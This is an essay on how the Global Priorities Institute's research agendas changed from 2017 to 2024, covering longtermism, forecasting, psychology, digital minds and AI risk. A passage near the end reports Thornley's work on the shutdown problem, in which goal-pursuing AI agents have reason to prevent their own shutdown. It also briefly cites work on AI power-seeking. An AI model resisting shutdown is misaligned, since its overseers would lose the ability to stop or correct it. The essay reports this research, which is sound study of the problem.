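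In *A research agenda for the Global Priorities Institute*, Greaves and MacAskill (2017) listed five topics in choosing between causes, including longtermism and animal welfare. They also wanted GPI "to gain widespread acceptance of the core tenets of EA [effective altruism] throughout academia".

Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2019) devoted the first of the two main parts of *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* to longtermism, which they expected to remain GPI's main focus for at least two years. They assumed that all the consequences of an action count, including indirect ones, and that a harm or benefit matters equally whenever and wherever it occurs. The second part covered general problems for anyone trying to do the most good, such as how to coordinate with other donors. The agenda combined philosophy and economics in one document. Animal welfare moved to an appendix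 of subjects that GPI was not working on, for reasons of capacity and focus. The agenda changed a lot in 14 months, but Greaves and MacAskill were the first two authors both times, so the change did not require new leaders.

The next version, *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2020), had nine research contributors instead of four. It kept the two parts but grouped the questions on longtermism by discipline.

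In November 2024, GPI replaced the shared document with three. The *Philosophy Research Agenda* (2024) has parts on the long-term future, mind and value, AI, and general issues in setting priorities. The *Economics Research Agenda* (2024) has two sections on AI, one about its effects on growth and politics and one about how to model and control AI agents. The third is the *Psychology and Behavioral Science Research Agenda* (2024).

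| Topic | February 2019 | October 2020 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longtermism | First of two main parts | First of two main parts | Section within the part on the long-term future |
| Forecasting | Appendix | Main text | Sections in economics and psychology |
| Institutions | Last section of the main text | Last section of the main text | Last section in philosophy |
| Animal welfare | Appendix | Appendix | Section in philosophy |
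| Psychology | Appendix | Appendix | Its own agenda |
| AI | No section | No section | Part of philosophy, two sections in economics |
| Minds | No section | No section | Part of philosophy |

The table makes the decline of longtermism look larger than it was. GPI said in a footnote that the new part on the long-term future was a revised version of the old core. It had dropped the title "the longtermism paradigm" because the title was confusing, since longtermism is also the name of a specific view. GPI also said that it was not collectively advocating a particular view, whereas its tone in 2017 had been missionary.

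### Arguments about longtermism

As early as 2017, Greaves and MacAskill invited researchers to criticise beliefs that effective altruists widely held but had never rigorously defended. GPI's own staff did so, and often criticised longtermism.

Tarsney's paper "The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism", which the Global Priorities Institute summarised in its 2018-19 report, considers the objection that the far future may be nearly impossible to predict. If so, an action's short-term effects could mostly determine its expected value, however important the far future is. Civilisation may grow, which raises the value at stake, but unrelated events could at any time wipe out whatever someone achieves today. If the chance of such an event were, for illustration, 1% a year, the chance that a benefit lasts 1,000 years would be about 1 in 23,000, so the later value would have to be very large to dominate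 the decision.

Mogensen challenged a different step in a 2019 working paper, "Staking Our Future". Greaves and MacAskill had argued for strong longtermism as a view about which options are best, and suggested that people therefore ought to choose those options. They relied on the principle that, roughly, when enough is at stake, people ought to do what is best even if they would otherwise be free not to. Mogensen argued that there are strong grounds for rejecting this principle. On that view, effects on the far future could determine which option is best without obliging anyone to choose it.

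In "The Scope of Longtermism", Thorstad questioned how often longtermism applies. Its supporters first developed it for philanthropists who are free to choose any cause, but some had begun to apply it to most human decisions. In Thorstad's version, longtermism holds for a decision only if some option has expected long-run benefits large enough to swamp the short-run effects. He argued that such options are rare, according to the abstract in the Global Priorities Institute's 2021 update. Longtermism would then often fail for someone working within a single cause area, and it could also fail once the analysis allows for people being unaware of some of their options.

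Trammell worked on the more practical question of when philanthropists should spend their money. Economists usually assume that all funders of a public good discount the future at the same rate. Trammell dropped that assumption and found that in many circumstances patient funders invest everything they have for a long time before spending any of it. The gain from doing this, over spending on a compromise schedule, can become arbitrarily large as the patient funder's share of the initial money shrinks.

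The questions Thorstad and Tarsney raised in these criticisms stayed on the Global Priorities Institute's agenda after they left. In 2024 the institute cited Thorstad on which decisions longtermism applies to, more than a year after he had left for Vanderbilt, and Tarsney on whether the case for longtermism depends on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs.

### Political institutions and forecasting

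GPI hired Barrett in 2020 partly to find out whether its philosophers should extend their research to politics. It then ran a year-long pilot and reported three topics that the group wanted to pursue. One was whether efforts at social change have thresholds or increasing returns. If a campaign achieves little until it reaches a critical size, extra help may do more good in a popular cause than in a neglected one, contrary to a common rule of thumb among effective altruists. The other topics were whether institutions should be more or less centralised, and how democracies could represent future generations and other people who cannot vote.

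GPI was already interested in institutions before Barrett joined. Its February 2019 research agenda had a section on them, though it was the last in the main text. When a reader asked that year whether the order of the sections was meaningful, GPI replied that it loosely tracked priorities, as far as keeping related subjects together allowed. Institutions came last again in the 2020 agenda, just as Barrett was joining, and in the 2024 philosophy agenda, after he had left.

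Barrett had more effect on the agenda's content. The philosophers' 2024 agenda includes a question about whether longtermism is more plausible for institutions than for individuals, and cites a forthcoming paper by Schmidt and Barrett. It cites Barrett again in a question about whether people who care about the long term should design open, experimental institutions instead of drawing up utopian blueprints. But a paper on thresholds that Barrett was writing with Fryxell does not appear in the final publication list.

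Greaves and colleagues also moved forecasting from an appendix to the main text of the agenda in October 2020. Tereick, who had recently joined, was among the contributors. One of their questions was how to reward accurate forecasts of events that the forecaster will not live to see. A year later, GPI thought long-term forecasting could become one of its main areas of research, particularly for the economists. It planned to build a network of interested people and draw up a list of forecasting questions that mattered to longtermism. Good forecasts would also help answer the objection that Tarsney had examined.

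Tereick left in 2023. The 2024 economics agenda still included the question about rewarding forecasters, but the final publication list of the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) has no paper by Tereick. The closest match is a 2021 article on short-run and long-run prediction that Antony Millner, a GPI affiliate, wrote with a co-author. The list would leave out unfinished work, so GPI may have made more progress than the list shows. Still, losing an economist seems to have hurt the research without changing the agenda.

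### Economics under Vivalt

Vivalt thought that GPI's economists had worked mostly on theory, and she wanted more empirical research. In the early 2010s she had compiled estimates of the effects of bed nets, deworming drugs and cash transfers, hoping to find the best intervention for each outcome, but the results varied too much. She reasoned that if effects are hard to predict in a field as well studied as global development, they must be harder to predict in fields with less evidence.

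Vivalt named Julian Jamison, Tereick and Mattie Toma as people she looked forward to working with. None of them was on the research staff by early 2025, although Jamison and Toma were affiliates. The Global Priorities Institute's agenda still covered Vivalt's interests. It included questions about when evidence reaches policymakers and how it changes their beliefs, and cited papers by Vivalt and Toma. Vivalt or Toma also wrote five of the nine items on evidence and policy in the final publication list, though one of Vivalt's dates from 2020, before she was director.

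Vivalt also wanted a wider network of economists outside Oxford. By late 2024 she was describing economics and psychology at GPI as "stubs", with outsiders doing most of the work GPI supported. She reasoned that universities want a variety of specialists, so academics who share an interest end up spread across many institutions. An institute that relied on its own postdocs and predocs would miss most of them, and successful postdocs become faculty elsewhere.

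The Global Priorities Institute's publication list supports her point about economics. Under six of its economics headings, including population and philanthropy, 28 of the 43 items have no author marked as GPI staff.

Vivalt said that the 2024 research agendas were mainly for researchers elsewhere and included topics that GPI did not intend to study itself. A new topic in them is therefore weak evidence that GPI's own staff had changed direction, and publications are better evidence.

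### Psychology and digital minds

Psychology is the clearest case of a hire shaping the research. Caviola wrote or co-wrote all 19 items under psychology in the publication list. They include studies of how people judge human extinction and of whether people can damage their reputations by warning about a risk.

GPI had planned to move into psychology before it hired Caviola. In late 2021, it said it would look for links with psychology, law and history, and in early 2023 Vivalt named psychology as a field it was trying to enter. Caviola had also already published a paper on population ethics with Mogensen and others in 2022. GPI carried out its plan for psychology by hiring Caviola, but it never created a team or an agenda for law or history.

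One reader objected in a comment on the Global Priorities Institute's announcement of the new agendas. The reader argued that decisions about dangerous technologies depend mostly on institutions, politics and economics, and that a programme to understand them should be perhaps 5% to 20% psychology. Someone, evidently Caviola, replied that values and beliefs affect how people deal with institutions, and that psychology was only one angle. The objection is partly fair as a criticism of GPI's coverage. If GPI had hired a historian or a political scientist, it would presumably have published a different third agenda.

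Research on minds also had its own agenda for a time. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value*, an undated draft, has three parts: which mental phenomena matter morally, which beings have them, and how to prepare for living alongside digital minds. GPI reused all three parts, with the same subsections, in its 2024 philosophy agenda. The answer to the first question affects how AI should be treated today, because some existing systems may already matter morally if a simple kind of desire is enough, but it is doubtful that any do if consciousness is required.

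Saad's interests fit this programme closely, and GPI cited his work in both documents. He or Patrick Butlin wrote six of the nine items under digital minds in the publication list, and Bales, Mogensen and Thomas wrote one each. Mogensen also wrote three of the six items under a separate heading, mind and value, on subjects such as whether pain is worse when it seems to last longer. He had been at GPI almost from the start and had previously written mostly about ethics and the far future, so some of the growth in this area came from an existing researcher changing subject.

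Thomas's paper "Simulation Expectation" was a GPI working paper in 2021, though GPI lists it under 2024, the year of its journal publication. He argued that a person is much more likely to be living in a computer simulation than at the ground level of reality. He also warned against assuming that discovering many simulations would raise the odds of being in one.

### Who wrote about AI risk

The Global Priorities Institute lists 13 philosophy items on risks from AI: one from 2023, nine from 2024 and three from 2025. No item has more than one GPI author.

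| Author | Items | Position in June 2022 | At GPI in February 2019? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Bales | 4 | Postdoctoral fellow | No |
| Elliott Thornley | 4 | Parfit Scholar | Probably not |
| David Thorstad | 2 | Postdoctoral fellow | No |
| Brad Saad | 2 | Not at GPI | No |
| Hilary Greaves | 1 | Director | Yes |

People already on staff in June 2022 account for seven of the 13, and adding Thornley brings the total to 11. So outside hires after that date, which Vivalt seems to have had in mind, can explain only a small part of this work.

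Publication delays make it less likely that later hires explain the journal articles on AI that appeared in 2023 and 2024. Tarsney's paper on the epistemic challenge took about four years to get from GPI's 2018-19 report to a journal, and Thomas's took three from working paper to journal. Some of the AI articles could therefore date from 2021 or 2022, before Vivalt, Saad or Caviola had arrived. Delays also keep some work by the newest staff off the list, but this effect is probably smaller because the list includes working papers.

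The result is different if the comparison starts earlier. Of the five authors, only Greaves was clearly at GPI when it published the February 2019 agenda. All five of Bales's items in the publication list are about AI, including one on digital minds. His work is better evidence that hiring changed the agenda than that existing staff changed their minds. But GPI was expanding when it hired him, and nobody had to leave to make room. New arrivals had a large effect on the agenda between 2019 and 2024, while departures had little.

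Thorstad and Thornley changed subject. Thorstad had written mainly about longtermism and decision-making under uncertainty, and he brought the same scepticism to AI. He wrote one paper against the hypothesis that AI will improve itself explosively and another on the limits of theorems about AI systems seeking power.

The publication list includes four papers by Thornley on future people and catastrophic risk and four on AI. The AI papers are about what he calls the shutdown problem. He describes it on the Global Priorities Institute's *Research* page as the problem of designing agents that shut down when someone presses a button and do not try to prevent or cause the pressing. The agents must also be good at their tasks, which makes the problem difficult because an agent that pursues a goal usually has a reason to stay switched on.

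His proposed solution is to train agents to have gaps in their preferences. Such an agent can prefer one outcome to another if both involve running for the same length of time. But it has no preference between running for longer and running for less time, so it has no reason to give anything up to delay its own shutdown. His fellowship at the Center for AI Safety may have influenced his choice of subject as much as anything at GPI.

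### Funders and progress in AI

Funders may have pushed GPI towards AI, but there is little evidence that they did. Open Philanthropy classed its grants to GPI in February and October 2023 as part of its work on global catastrophic risks. It was also funding its own programme on risks from advanced AI, so it would presumably have welcomed papers on the subject, but it did not mention AI when it described the purpose of the GPI grants. Effective altruists' interest in AI does not explain the timing of GPI's move, because Greaves and MacAskill had already called AI a particular focus of the movement in 2017.

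Progress in AI explains the timing of GPI's turn toward AI better than staff turnover does. Vivalt said in early 2023 that GPI's philosophers and economists were looking for ways to contribute because AI could be highly consequential in the near future. Economists whom GPI did not employ were also turning to AI. Charles Jones, an affiliate, published an article in 2024 on the trade-off between economic growth from AI and existential risk, which turnover at GPI cannot explain. Work on AI in GPI's network also began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Trammell and Anton Korinek had a working paper on AI and economic growth by October 2020, and Greaves and colleagues cited it in that month's agenda.

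GPI would therefore probably have written more about AI after 2022 regardless of who worked there, but the specific questions it studied depended more on its staff. Without Thornley and Saad, the publication list would have none of its four papers on shutdown and only five of its nine on digital minds.
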